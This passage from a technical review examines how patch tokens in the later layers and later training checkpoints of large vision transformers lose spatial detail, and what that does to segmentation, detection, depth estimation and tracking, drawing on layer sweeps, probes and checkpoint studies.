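# Loss of Spatial Detail in the Deeper Layers of Large Pretrained Vision Models, and What It Does to Segmentation and Detection

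## Patch tokens, layers and dense prediction

A vision transformer is a neural network that divides an image into a grid of small squares and keeps one vector, called a patch token, for each square. Developers reuse vision transformers pretrained on millions or billions of images as general-purpose encoders for image classification, search and the visual input of multimodal language models. They also use them for dense prediction, which covers tasks that need an answer for each place in the image, such as segmentation, detection, depth estimation and tracking. Dense prediction depends on patch tokens that still describe their own squares. In many large encoders, tokens from the last layers work less well for these tasks than tokens from earlier layers. The output tokens can also deteriorate as pretraining continues, even while image classification improves.

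### From image to tokens

The design comes from *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues at Google, 2020), which cuts an image of H by W pixels into squares of P by P pixels, giving N = HW/P² patches. The network flattens each patch into a list of numbers, one per pixel and colour channel, and a trained linear projection turns the list into a vector of D entries. For example, a 448 by 448 image with 14-pixel patches gives a 32 by 32 grid of 1,024 patch tokens, each computed from 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers. PEcore G, a Meta encoder presented in *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025), uses these image and patch sizes, with vectors of 1,536 entries and 50 layers.

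The network adds a position embedding to every token before the first layer, because attention by itself ignores order. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also placed an extra vector, the class token (CLS), at the front of the sequence, and its final state serves as the summary of the whole image. Some later encoders instead use attention pooling, in which a small block after the last layer forms a weighted mixture of all the patch tokens.

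Each layer then updates every token in two steps:

- z′ = z + attention(norm(z))
- z″ = z′ + feed-forward(norm(z′))

Here z is a token as it enters the layer, z″ is the same token as it leaves, and "norm" rescales the vector. In the attention step, each token produces a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the token's query with the keys of all tokens, converts the results into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values. The feed-forward step is a small two-layer network that processes each token separately. The "z +" and "z′ +" terms are residual connections, which means each step adds a correction to the token instead of replacing it.

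Only attention moves information between patches, and it can do so across the whole image from the first layer onwards. With 1,024 tokens, each attention head computes about a million weights per layer. The number of tokens stays the same in every layer, so the grid at layer 50 is as fine as the grid at layer 1, but the architecture does not guarantee that a token at layer 50 still describes the patch it started from. The residual path carries the original content forward, but what later layers add can outweigh or cancel it, depending on what the network learned to compute.

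### What the pretraining losses supervise

Image-text contrastive pretraining, which OpenAI's CLIP popularized, encodes each image and each caption in a batch as a single vector, and trains matching pairs to be similar and mismatched pairs to be dissimilar. On the image side, the loss depends only on the pooled vector. The patch tokens receive a training signal only through the pooling step, so the loss is the same for any patch tokens that produce the same image vector. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes CLIP as having learned only a global alignment between images and text.

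Their own encoder, also from Meta, is self-supervised, so it needs no captions. Training uses two copies of the network, a student and a teacher whose weights are a running average of the student's. An image-level loss trains the student to match the teacher's summary across different crops of an image. A second loss, iBOT, hides some patches from the student and trains it to reproduce the teacher's output at each hidden position, which gives individual patch tokens their own target. The two losses have equal weight in the first phase of DINOv3 training. Self-supervised training does not always include patch supervision, however, since the image-level loss can be used alone.

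Captioning lies somewhere in between. A text decoder generates the caption, drawing on the unpooled patch tokens at each word. The training signal therefore reaches the patches without a bottleneck, but it doesn't specify what any individual token should encode, because the decoder can get the word "dog" from whichever token holds that information. *Multimodal Autoregressive Pre-training of Large Vision Encoders* (Fini, Shukor and colleagues at Apple, 2024) extended the idea with a decoder that generates raw image patches as well as text.

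Google DeepMind's *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) combines all of these. It trains the pooled vector with an image-text loss and attaches a decoder to the un-pooled patch tokens. The decoder writes captions, predicts the box that a phrase refers to, and describes the contents of a given box, so part of its task depends on location. After 80% of training, SigLIP 2 adds a self-distillation loss and a masked-prediction loss with a quarter of the weight. The masked-prediction loss hides half of the patches and sets a target for each hidden one.

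### Tasks and scores

Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road or sky, to every pixel. The usual score is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, the number of pixels given that class in both the prediction and the ground truth is divided by the number given it in either, and the results are averaged over classes. If a road covers 100 pixels and the prediction marks 100 pixels as road, 80 of them correctly, the intersection is 80, the union is 120 and the IoU for road is 0.67. Common datasets are ADE20K, which labels everyday scenes with 150 classes, and the smaller PASCAL VOC.

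A detector predicts a box and a class for each object. A predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with a true box exceeds a threshold. Average precision (AP) summarises the fraction of predicted boxes that are correct as the detector finds more of the true objects. On the COCO dataset, the score is also averaged over a range of overlap thresholds. Depth estimation predicts the distance from the camera to the surface shown at each pixel. It is scored by root mean square error (RMSE), where lower is better, and its standard test sets are NYUv2 for indoor scenes and KITTI for driving.

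In tracking, the system receives the outline of an object in the first frame of a video and must follow the object through the rest. The DAVIS benchmark scores this with J&F, the average of region overlap and contour accuracy. Tracking depends most heavily on precise local matching, whereas segmentation and detection also require recognizing what kind of thing a patch shows.

### Testing an encoder

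Evaluating an encoder without any further training tests its features most directly. For tracking, Bolya and colleagues take each patch of a new frame, find the most similar patches in the preceding seven frames, and copy their labels. Researchers call such tests zero-shot, a term they also use for open-vocabulary segmentation, which labels patches by matching them to text embeddings of arbitrary class names.

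A frozen-feature test holds the encoder's weights fixed and trains a head on top. The head may be a linear probe, a single linear layer that shows what is easy to read from a token, or something considerably larger. Bolya and colleagues use a linear probe for ADE20K, a multi-stage convolutional head for depth, and the standard Mask R-CNN detector for detection, training only the parts above the encoder. The choice of head matters because the same features can score low with a linear layer and high with a large decoder.

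Full fine-tuning also changes the encoder's weights, so the results depend much more on how good a starting point the encoder is than on what its output contained beforehand. On COCO, for example, the frozen last layer of PEcore G did significantly worse than its best layer, which was on par with DINOv2, Meta's earlier self-supervised encoder. But after full fine-tuning, PEcore G reached 57.0 box AP and DINOv2 reached 57.2.

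Siméoni and colleagues' comparison of frozen encoders is useful because they adjusted the input size so that every model produced 1,024 patch tokens for segmentation. All scores come from a linear layer on the last layer's patch tokens.

| Encoder | Pretraining | ADE20K mIoU (higher is better) | NYUv2 depth RMSE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEcore G | Contrastive, with a light masked-patch regulariser | 38.9 | 0.590 |
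| SigLIP 2 g | Contrastive and captioning, patch loss late in training | 42.7 | 0.494 |
| Web-DINO 7B | Self-supervised, a scaled-up DINOv2 | 42.7 | 0.466 |
| DINOv2 g | Self-supervised, with patch loss | 49.5 | 0.372 |
| DINOv3 7B | Self-supervised, with patch loss and a late repair stage | 55.9 | 0.309 |

The ranking broadly favours encoders trained with a target for each patch, but the models also differ in size, data and much else, so it is not a controlled experiment. Web-DINO is another reason for caution, since it follows the DINOv2 approach at several times the size but does no better than SigLIP 2 on ADE20K.

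### What "loss of spatial information" can mean

A poor score on the last layer has at least three possible explanations. The spatial detail may be gone, so that no decoder could recover it from the final tokens. It may have moved to other tokens, so that the token at a given position no longer describes that position. Or it may still be in the right token, but in a form that a linear layer or a similarity comparison cannot extract.

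A linear probe cannot tell these apart, because all of them lower its score. A larger head on the same frozen tokens can help. If a head that processes each token separately recovers the detail, the detail was there but hard to read. If only a head that mixes tokens recovers it, some of the detail had probably moved to other tokens, although such a head can also infer missing detail from the surroundings. If every head fails, that is evidence that the detail is gone, but not proof. Full fine-tuning does little to answer this question, because it can change the late layers so that they preserve detail still present in earlier layers.

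Bolya and colleagues found that, from layer 33 of PEcore G, a few background patch tokens turn into global tokens, which carry image-wide rather than local information and which every other token attends to. Tracking compares patches directly and cannot use these tokens, and its score peaks just before they appear. Tasks that rely more on meaning, or that have larger decoders, do well with later layers. Judged by tracking alone, those layers would have seemed worse overall.

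Loss of spatial detail can also refer either to loss with depth, seen by comparing layers within one finished encoder, or to training-time degradation, seen by comparing the same layer, normally the last, across successive checkpoints. Siméoni and colleagues reported training-time degradation for models with a patch-level loss. In principle an encoder can show either effect without the other, so evidence about one is not automatically evidence about the other.

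### The limit of the patch grid

Patch size also limits spatial detail, equally at every layer. In the 448-pixel example, one token covers 196 pixels, and a linear head produces a single set of class scores for all of them. A bicycle spoke or a distant pole is much narrower than the patch. Interpolation can smooth the resulting map, but it cannot place a boundary that the head never predicted. Larger input images help because the patch size stays the same and the number of tokens grows, but the computation needed for attention rises with the square of that number.

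In *Scaling Laws in Patchification*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) retrained the same networks with smaller patches to measure the accuracy lost to the patch grid. They mostly used Adventurer, an architecture that handles long sequences with less computation than attention. With a base-sized model and only a linear head, ADE20K mIoU rose from 44.0 with 16-pixel patches to 45.5, 46.3 and 46.8 with patches of 8, 4 and 2 pixels. On COCO, box AP rose from 48.4 to 50.3 between 16 and 4 pixels. A large decoder head added 1.7 mIoU points at 16 pixels, but less with smaller patches. To check that the gain did not come from the longer sequence alone, the researchers kept the 16-pixel patches and interpolated extra tokens between them. ImageNet classification accuracy then rose by at most 0.2 points, compared with 1.9 points for real 2-pixel patches.

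They attribute the gains to information that large patches compress away. The first projection need not discard anything, because a 16×16-pixel colour patch contains 768 numbers and the base model of Dosovitskiy and colleagues gives each token 768 entries. But a coarse grid does make one vector represent a whole square of the image. A finer grid takes far more compute. For a standard base-sized vision transformer, one pass through ImageNet took 0.36 GPU hours with 16-pixel patches and about 80 with 2-pixel patches.

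The gain of 2.8 mIoU points from 64 times as many tokens is also modest beside the 17 points that separate the encoders in the table above. The two figures are only roughly comparable because they come from different experiments on different models. But the encoders in the table all had 1,024 tokens, so grid size cannot explain why some of them segment so much better than others.

SeeFine, a method from November 2026, makes the separation clearer because it refines the grid without changing the encoder's weights. Kubaty, Blazhko and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Vision Transformers Through the Looking Glass*. It applies the existing patch projection at every pixel instead of every 14th or 16th, which yields one token per pixel. For a 448-pixel image with 14-pixel patches, that means 200,704 tokens, far too many for ordinary attention. SeeFine sorts them into 14² = 196 "phases", each a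 copy of the original 32 by 32 grid with a slightly different offset. Each patch token attends only to its own phase and to one class token that all phases share. It therefore works within a grid like the one used in training, and the computation needed for attention falls by a factor of about 196.

The shared class token attends to the tokens of all phases, and with 200,704 of them, its own share of the attention would be close to zero. SeeFine corrects for this by adding log(n/N_ref) to the class token's attention score, where n is the number of patch tokens in the comparison and N_ref is the number during pretraining. If all the other scores are equal, this restores the class token's original share. Without the correction, classification accuracy fell on most of the models tested.

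Kubaty and colleagues tested SeeFine on PASCAL VOC segmentation with a frozen encoder and a frozen text head. The ordinary model scored 61.19 mIoU as released and 63.67 after they fixed a misalignment in its upsampling. SeeFine reached 66.56, a gain of 2.89 points over the corrected model, which is the fair baseline. Simply overlapping the patches gave 65.46. SeeFine took 1.25 seconds per image, against about 0.02 for either alternative. On ImageNet, six classifiers with their original heads gained up to 1.13 percentage points.

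SeeFine gets its extra detail by sampling between the original grid points, not by improving the features at them. When Kubaty and colleagues supplied the class-token states of an ordinary run, SeeFine reproduced the DINOv3 features at the original patch positions with a mean relative error of about one part in a million. They list the checkpoint's weaknesses among the method's limitations. If an encoder's last layer works poorly for segmentation, SeeFine will produce a finer map of the same poor features.

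## Testing each layer of a frozen encoder

When an encoder's last layer has poor features, an earlier layer might have better ones. Researchers check this with a layer sweep, in which they freeze the encoder and score the patch tokens from each layer on the same task. The best-to-last gap is the best layer's score minus the last layer's. It measures how much performance a user loses by using the last layer, the encoder's usual output, instead of the best one.

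### The Perception Encoder sweeps

Bolya and colleagues tested every layer of three large encoders: their own PEcore G, trained contrastively; AIMv2-3B, the captioning encoder of Fini and colleagues; and DINOv2-g, trained by self-supervision with a loss on patches. All three used a 32 by 32 grid of tokens.

Tracking again involved no training. For the other tasks, the researchers trained a separate head on each encoder layer. They used a linear probe for segmentation, Mask R-CNN for detection, and DPT, a multi-stage head that also combines neighbouring tokens, for depth. NYUv2 is a small dataset and the depth results were noisy, so they trained every depth head for 20 epochs and kept the lowest validation error. They trained the detection heads for 15 epochs on COCO, cutting each 1,024-pixel image into windows of 32 by 32 tokens that the frozen encoder processed separately.

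The curves differ by pretraining. AIMv2-3B did well on classification and on image question answering, where a language model receives the tokens, but its tracking and detection scores peaked in the middle of the network and then dropped. DINOv2-g did well on detection and depth, but its question-answering scores peaked in the middle and fell by the end. The middle layers of PEcore G came close to AIMv2-3B on language tasks and to DINOv2-g on spatial ones, but nearly all of its curves fell quickly over the last layers.

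Bolya and colleagues observed that the fall in performance over the last layers is smaller when the task resembles the pretraining objective. This suggests that those layers convert general features into ones suited to that objective. They cite an older example, iGPT, a model trained to predict an image piece by piece, which classified images best from its middle layers.

Detection performance in PEcore G peaks especially sharply, at around layer 40 of 50. Bolya and colleagues also tested smaller contrastive models, using a lower resolution and only even-numbered layers. With their improved training recipe, the best layer kept improving on detection as models grew to the two billion parameters of PEcore G, while the last layer stagnated, so the gap between them widened. However, PEcore G also had a different training schedule from the smaller models.

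The published curves rescale each task so that the worst and best scores among the models mark the ends of the axis. They show which layer of an encoder scores best, but not how many points the encoder loses by the last layer. The table below therefore gives raw scores. Each cell has the best layer's score, then the last layer's, with the number of the best layer in brackets.

| Encoder (number of layers) | Main pretraining | DAVIS tracking, J&F (higher is better) | ADE20K segmentation, mIoU (higher is better) | NYUv2 depth, RMSE (lower is better) |
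|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-L (24) | Contrastive | 39.4 / 37.1 (17) | 39.4 / 38.3 (19) | 0.366 / 0.397 (19) |
| SigLIP-so (27) | Contrastive | 48.7 / 36.3 (16) | 40.1 / 38.3 (22) | 0.339 / 0.369 (21) |
| PEcore G (50) | Contrastive | 56.8 / 42.8 (32) | 41.5 / 38.6 (44) | 0.249 / 0.309 (39) |
| SigLIP 2 so (27) | Contrastive, captioning, late patch loss | 51.4 / 45.3 (15) | 44.0 / 42.9 (24) | 0.306 / 0.329 (25) |
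| SigLIP 2 g (40) | Contrastive, captioning, late patch loss | 43.5 / 38.8 (32) | 42.1 / 41.3 (34) | 0.302 / 0.324 (34) |
| AIMv2-3B (24) | Captioning and patch generation | 54.7 / 29.3 (13) | 41.6 / 31.9 (20) | 0.311 / 0.326 (16) |
| DINOv2-L (24) | Self-supervised, with patch loss | 58.7 / 58.2 (23) | 47.3 / 47.3 (24) | 0.297 / 0.308 (23) |
| DINOv2-g (40) | Self-supervised, with patch loss | 58.5 / 58.5 (40) | 48.7 / 48.4 (37) | 0.279 / 0.290 (27) |

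Comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows because these encoders ran at different input sizes. For example, CLIP-L took 224-pixel images and so produced only 256 patch tokens, while PEcore G produced 1,024.

Tracking scores drop much more than segmentation scores at the last layer. Averaged over the eight encoders, the gap between the best layer and the last is 8.2 points on DAVIS and 2.2 points on ADE20K. PEcore G's last layer scores a quarter below its best layer on tracking but only 7% below on segmentation. A token that has absorbed information from the rest of a large region, such as road or sky, can still indicate the right class, but it is harder to tell from its neighbours when matching it to the next frame. Tracking also has no trained head to compensate.

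The gap between the best and last layers also depends on pretraining. The two DINOv2 encoders drop by at most half a point on tracking and segmentation. AIMv2-3B drops by 25.4 points on tracking and 9.7 on segmentation, the largest drops in the table for both tasks. Purely contrastive training does not always produce a large gap, since CLIP-L drops by only 2.3 points on tracking. But CLIP-L's best layer scores just 39.4, so a small gap can also occur when every layer is poor.

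The last layer of AIMv2-3B is nearly useless for tracking compared with layer 13, but its depth error is only 5% higher than the best layer's. The DPT head evidently extracts plenty of spatial information from tokens that direct matching cannot use, though some of it may come from combining neighbouring tokens. This explanation fits PEcore G less well. Even with the same type of head, its depth error is 24% higher at the last layer than at layer 39, so a large decoder did not make up for the changes in the final 11 layers.

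The best layer within a single encoder varies by task. In PEcore G, it is layer 32 for tracking (just before global tokens appear), layer 39 for depth and layer 44 for segmentation. A language model did best with features from layer 47. Even when the best layer is far from the end, the last layer can be nearly as good. DINOv2-g estimates depth best from layer 27 of 40, but the last layer's error is only 4% higher.

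The choice of layer can change which encoder looks better. PEcore G estimates depth less accurately than DINOv2-g at the last layer, but clearly more accurately when each encoder uses its best layer, with an error of 0.249 against 0.279. On segmentation, DINOv2-g leads by 9.8 mIoU points at the last layer and by 7.2 when each encoder uses its best. Most of the segmentation gap therefore comes from PEcore G's features being weaker at every depth, and only a minority from the decline in the last layers.

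In every such table, the best layer's score is the maximum of 24 to 50 scores, some of them noisy, so its gap over the last layer can never be negative and will usually be slightly positive by chance. Gaps of a few tenths of a point therefore mean little, but the 14 points that PEcore G loses on tracking are too many to explain this way. PEspatial, a version of the same encoder that Meta fine-tuned to bring the middle-layer features to the output, scored 61.5 at its last layer, which was also its best.

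### Boundaries and depth in a small classifier

The encoders above have hundreds of millions to billions of parameters, and most were trained on captions or unlabelled images. In *From Edges to Depth*, Sanghavi (2026) tested a smaller and older type of model, ViT-B/16, which has 12 layers and 86 million parameters and which Google trained only to classify images into ImageNet-21k categories.

Sanghavi probed the token of every 16-pixel patch for two properties. The boundary probe predicts whether the patch touches an object contour, using the 500 human-annotated images of BSDS500. The depth probe predicts the average distance to the surfaces in the patch, using indoor images from NYUv2. Each probe is linear, has 769 parameters, and is applied to one token at a time, so it cannot use the tokens of neighbouring patches.

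As a control, Sanghavi repeated everything on a network with random weights. Anything a probe can extract from an untrained network comes from the dataset and the architecture, not from learning. The table gives boundary scores as average precision, which measures how well the probe ranks patches that touch a contour above patches that do not, and depth scores as mean absolute error in metres.

| Layer | Boundaries, trained (higher is better) | Boundaries, random weights | Depth error, trained (lower is better) | Depth error, random weights |
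|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before attention) | 0.456 | 0.392 | 1.13 | 1.20 |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.601 | 0.875 | 1.11 |
| 6 | 0.832 | 0.599 | 0.878 | 1.09 |
| 8 | 0.803 | 0.599 | 0.875 | 1.12 |
| 12 (last) | 0.617 | 0.593 | 0.992 | 1.09 |

Boundary scores rise steeply over the first three layers, reach 0.817 at layer 3, and peak at layers 5 and 6. At layer 12 the trained network is only 0.024 ahead of the random one, so a linear probe can recover almost none of the boundary information that training had added in the middle layers. Depth information declines less. The depth error at layer 12 is 13% higher than at its lowest, but still lower than the random network's. Sanghavi says that both signals collapse at the last layer, which is a fair description for boundaries but too strong for depth.

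Sanghavi's main conclusion is that the network builds local structure first and scene layout two or three layers later. The evidence for that order is weak. Depth error is lowest at layer 8, but layer 5 matches it to the nearest millimetre, so depth has a plateau from layer 5 to layer 8 with no distinct peak. Sanghavi also trained larger probes with a hidden layer and 197,000 parameters. With those, boundaries peaked at layers 6 and 7 and depth at layer 6, so the delay disappeared.

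Two further experiments were meant to go beyond correlation. The linear depth probe computes w·h + b, where h is the token, w a list of 768 trained weights and b a constant. The vector w therefore defines a single direction in the token space. Sanghavi removed that direction from every token:

- h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ, where ŵ is w scaled to length one

Removing ŵ, the direction of the probe's weight vector w, raised the error by between 49% and 165%, depending on the layer. Removing a random direction instead changed it by less than 2% at layers 5, 6, 8 and 12. This result follows largely from the arithmetic, because after ŵ is removed, w·h′ is zero and the probe outputs the constant b for every patch in every image, whatever the network contains. A random direction in 768 dimensions is almost perpendicular to w, so removing it hardly changes the probe's output. A more informative test would train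 a new probe on the altered tokens to see whether other directions also carry depth information. Sanghavi acknowledges the circularity and says the experiment shows that the direction matters to the probe, not that the network uses depth when it classifies images.

The second experiment, activation patching, intervenes in the network itself. Sanghavi chose 20 pairs of images with strongly contrasting depth. At one layer, the part of each token that lies along the depth direction was swapped for the corresponding part from the other image:

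- h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ + (h_other·ŵ)ŵ

Sanghavi left the other 767 dimensions unchanged, ran the remaining layers as usual, and measured how far the depth probes at later layers moved towards the other image's depth. After a swap at layer 8, 76% of the effect remained one layer later, 40% two layers later and 18% at layer 12. After a swap at layer 1, only 12% remained one layer later and 5% two layers later.

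Sanghavi infers that the network partly recomputes depth at each layer instead of just carrying it forward, but the result could also arise without recomputation. The residual connections carry the swapped component forward, but each layer has its own probe, and a later probe that relies on a somewhat different direction would register only part of that component. Either way, the depth signal at layer 8 has a longer-lasting influence than the one at layer 1. The experiment covers only one model and indoor scenes, and it does not test whether the swap changes the predicted image class.

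### Thin structures

The choice of layer matters a great deal for blood vessels and distant roads, which often fill only part of a patch, whereas road surfaces and living rooms fill many. *FoRIS* (Hu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studied segmentation from an example, in which the system receives one image with a marked region and has to mark the same kind of thing in another image. Without any training, the method groups the patch tokens inside the marked region, compares them with the tokens of the new image, and refines the resulting map using votes from matching patches and clusters of similar patches.

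The encoder was DINOv3-L, a 24-layer model from the same family as the 7-billion-parameter model that came top in Siméoni and colleagues' comparison. FoRIS uses the last layer by default, but Hu and colleagues ran it on all 24 layers, at three input sizes, on retinal blood vessels and on roads in aerial images. The table gives mIoU with a single example. Layer numbers start at 0, so the last layer is 23.

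| Target and layer | 512 pixels | 1,024 pixels | 2,048 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vessels, best layer | 21.9 (layers 19 to 21) | 33.4 (layer 19) | 41.7 (layer 20) |
| Vessels, last layer | 15.1 | 19.7 | 20.5 |
| Roads, best layer | 10.0 (layer 19) | 16.7 (layer 19) | 23.9 (layer 19) |
| Roads, last layer | 8.9 | 13.3 | 18.8 |

Raising the input resolution from 512 to 2,048 pixels gives the encoder 16 times as many patch tokens. On vessels, this almost doubles the best layer's score and adds 5.4 points to the last layer's, so the gap between them grows from 6.8 points to 21.2. At 2,048 pixels, most of the drop happens between layer 22, which scores 35.7, and layer 23, which scores 20.5. In PEcore G, the decline is spread over many layers.

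The choice of layer also matters more than the choice of method. At 1,024 pixels, using layer 19 instead of the last layer adds 13.7 points on vessels, while FoRIS is 7.4 points ahead of INSID3, an earlier method with the same encoder, when both use the last layer. The default settings of FoRIS come from experiments with last-layer features, so they are unlikely to have favoured the middle layers.

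Input resolution hardly matters for ordinary objects. On COCO, FoRIS scores 59.5 at 512 pixels and 61.0 at 1,760. For thin targets such as vessels, a larger input reduces the share of background in each vessel token, but the full improvement appears only in layers that have kept neighbouring tokens distinct.

Hu and colleagues attribute the drop at layer 23 to a final block that specialises in global meaning at the expense of fine detail, but their sweep does not test this explanation. It does show that a patch-level loss during pretraining does not guarantee a good last layer for every purpose. DINOv2 had almost no gap on ADE20K or DAVIS, but those tests use a different encoder and mostly compact objects, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of thin targets from that of the change from DINOv2 to DINOv3. The best setting in the sweep, five examples at 2,048 pixels, reached only 44.9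 on vessels.

### Matching phrases to places

Referring segmentation means finding the region that a phrase such as "the chair on the left" describes. Zero-shot systems usually use a separate segmentation model to propose masks, encode each proposed region with a frozen image-text encoder, and choose the mask whose final embedding best matches the phrase.

In *Blind to Position, Biased in Language*, An, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested how much the features of such encoders depend on where things are in an image. They cut an image into tiles, shuffled the tiles, encoded the original and shuffled images, and put the shuffled image's patch features back in their original order. For each layer, they then averaged the cosine similarity between corresponding patches. A high average means that rearranging the image barely affected the features. Middle layers were sensitive to the arrangement,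 while the final embedding was nearly unaffected by it.

Low sensitivity to moving the tiles at the last layer shows that the features encode little about how the parts of the image relate to each other, which is what a phrase like "on the left" requires. It does not by itself show a loss of local detail. A token that carries only image-wide information will hardly change when the tiles move, because the image still contains the same tiles, and a token that encodes only its own patch will hardly change either, because its patch moves with it.

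To use the middle layers, An and colleagues compare their patch features with the phrase and build a map of the places that match. They threshold the map to get a rough region, and add a bonus to each proposed mask according to its overlap with that region. The encoder and the mask proposals stay the same. Averaged over nine test splits of the RefCOCO family of datasets, the gain was between 1 and 7 mIoU points:

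- With CLIP ViT-B/16, mIoU rose by 1.1 points when the masks came from the segmentation model SAM, and by 4.5 points when they came from Mask2Former.
- With DFN ViT-H/14, another contrastive encoder, it rose by 6.3 to 7.0 points with Mask2Former.
- With SigLIP ViT-B/16, it rose by 0.9 to 1.4 points with Mask2Former.

The SigLIP average includes losses on all three splits of RefCOCO itself, where the fixed-layer version of the method scored between 1.9 and 3.7 points below the baseline. The gains came from the two sister datasets. RefCOCO's phrases use spatial terms more explicitly than theirs, so the method did worst where better positional information should have helped most. The pattern looked better for CLIP ViT-B/16 on RefCOCOg, where mIoU improved by 20.8% on phrases with a spatial cue and by 15.6% on the rest. The large gain on phrases without such cues suggests that the middle layers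 mainly helped localise objects and only partly added positional information.

An and colleagues got similar results however they chose the layer. With CLIP ViT-B/16, a fixed layer, a layer chosen by the shuffling test and a layer chosen by how well its map formed clusters gave results within 0.4 points of each other, and the automatic choices were mostly layers in the middle of the network.

However, the features in those layers cannot be compared directly with text. In several middle layers, the patches of the described object had the lowest similarity to the phrase. An and colleagues had to reverse the sign of the patch features before projecting them into the space shared with text, and leaving out either this step or the clustering lowered performance by 4 to 11%. The useful information was present at that depth, but the encoder's output projection did not map it correctly because training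 had fitted that projection to the last layer.

*Cascade-CLIP* (2024) reports a similar problem in segmenting classes that have no training examples. CLIP's middle layers contain rich local detail, but adding them directly to the last layers made segmentation worse, probably because it disturbed the match between image and text features. The method therefore gives each group of layers its own decoder for comparison with text, and with this change the middle layers improved the results.

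### What a probe score measures

A probe measures how easily a particular head, trained on a particular amount of data, can extract a property from the tokens. A high score shows that the property is present in the tokens if a control rules out simpler explanations. For example, Sanghavi's random network gave a depth error of about 1.1 metres without having learned anything, probably because the lower part of an indoor photograph tends to be closer to the camera and the probe can get each patch's position from the position embeddings. Even with a control, a high score does not show that the encoder uses the property for its own task.

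A low score is harder to interpret, because it can result from how the probe was trained rather than from what the tokens contain. Sanghavi's larger probe can represent anything that the linear one can, and both had the same information at layer 12, yet the larger probe's depth error was 1.26 metres against 0.99 for the linear probe. The larger probe presumably overfitted the 675 training images.

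The size of the head can change how one encoder compares with another. With the linear layer used by Siméoni and colleagues, the last layer of PEcore G had a NYUv2 depth error 59% higher than that of DINOv2-g. With the DPT head used by Bolya and colleagues, the difference between the same two layers was 7%. The two groups also differed in other training details, so the head may not account for the whole change. Still, it is hard to see how the final tokens of PEcore G could support an error of 0.309 with the DPT head if their depth information were gone. Much of that information was present in a form that a linear layer could not use.

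Cho, Kim and Choi (2026) ran a cleaner test in *SPACE-CLIP*, changing only the layers and repeating each run five times. They trained a depth decoder with 12 million parameters on a frozen CLIP ViT-B/16. One branch of the decoder always received layers 3, 6, 9 and 12. The other received early layers (0, 1 and 2), middle layers (4, 5 and 7) or late layers (8, 10 and 11). The average relative depth error on NYUv2 was 0.128 with early layers, 0.121 with middle layers and 0.123 with late layers.

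The difference between middle and late layers is about as large as the variation between repeated runs. The middle layers did better in only three of the five runs overall, but in all five near depth boundaries, where their error was 0.139 against 0.143 for the late layers. A decoder that already uses four depths of the encoder is evidently not very sensitive to which further layers it gets. Cho and colleagues also filtered out the fine spatial variation in the second branch's input. This raised the error near boundaries for early, middle and late layers, so the late layers still held fine detail that the decoder was using. But filtering also gives the decoder inputs unlike those it was trained on, which may account for part of the increase.

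Resolution and the number of examples can also change which layer works best. In the FoRIS experiments on vessels at 2,048 pixels, layer 20 was best with one example and layer 13 was best with five. With more examples, the method could presumably make better use of the earlier layer's more varied features.

Normalisation is a less visible choice. Most encoders rescale their tokens once more after the last layer, so a researcher testing a middle layer has to decide whether to apply that step to its tokens. An and colleagues did, using the encoder's own final normalisation. The scale of the tokens also tends to change with depth, because every layer adds to them. Bolya and colleagues trained their segmentation heads with a single learning rate of 0.001, which can suit tokens of one scale better than another. These settings may explain a difference of a point or two between adjacent layers,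 but the collapse of the last layer in tracking is too large for that and involves no trained head.

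## Following one encoder through its pretraining

A layer sweep examines a finished encoder, but researchers can also score the last layer at successive checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during pretraining. For many self-supervised encoders, the checkpoint with the best patch tokens comes well before the end of pretraining.

### The DINOv3 curves

Siméoni and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter encoder for a million iterations, each on a batch of 4,096 images. After a warm-up, they kept the learning rate, the weight decay and the teacher's averaging rate constant. Many runs change these settings on a schedule, which makes it hard to separate the effect of longer training from that of the schedule.

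Checkpoints saved during pretraining were tested with two linear layers, one that classified ImageNet images from the class token and one that segmented PASCAL VOC images from the patch tokens. ImageNet accuracy rose throughout, but VOC mIoU started to decline after about 200,000 iterations and ended below its early level. A ViT-g with 1.1 billion parameters also gained accuracy throughout and lost mIoU after about 200,000 iterations, though its mIoU fell less relative to its starting level.

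Two other experiments on the 7B model allow a rough estimate of the loss on ADE20K. A version trained for only 150,000 iterations scored 86.6% on ImageNet and 53.0 mIoU on ADE20K, while one trained for the full first phase scored 88.2% and 50.3 mIoU. The 2.7-point drop is approximate because these were separate runs.

The decline began before the encoder could have seen most of its training images. The main dataset has 1.689 billion images, and 200,000 batches contain about 820 million. Memorising individual images is therefore an unlikely cause, although by then the encoder had gone through ImageNet-1k, which filled a tenth of the batches, more than 60 times.

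To see what had changed in the tokens, Siméoni and colleagues picked one patch and mapped its cosine similarity to every other patch in the image. At 200,000 iterations the maps were smooth and well localised, but by 600,000 many unrelated patches had become highly similar to the chosen one. The similarity between the class token and the patch tokens also rose gradually, which they interpret as the patch tokens becoming less local.

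This differs from the global tokens that appear in PEcore G. The 7B model did develop such tokens in an early test. They had unusually long vectors and appeared in the sky and other plain areas. Adding four registers, which are extra tokens with no image content, removed them, and the lengths of the patch vectors then stayed stable throughout training. Segmentation still deteriorated, so checking vector lengths would not have revealed the problem.

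Registers did not remove a second kind of outlier. A few of the 4,096 entries in each token became very large, with similar values in every patch and every image. These entries grew from layer to layer through to the output, and also grew during training. They could raise the similarity between any two tokens, because vectors that share a few huge entries point in nearly the same direction. But removing them after training hardly changed performance, and the final normalisation scales them down, so they probably do not explain the lost mIoU.

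### Sixteen self-supervised methods

Siméoni and colleagues saw the decline only in models larger than ViT-L, which has about 300 million parameters. Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Structural Degradation in Dense Representations for Self-supervised Learning*, found it in much smaller models. They retrained sixteen self-supervised methods on ImageNet-1k, mostly for 800 epochs, or passes through the dataset. Nine of the methods used ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and the other seven used small or base-sized transformers.

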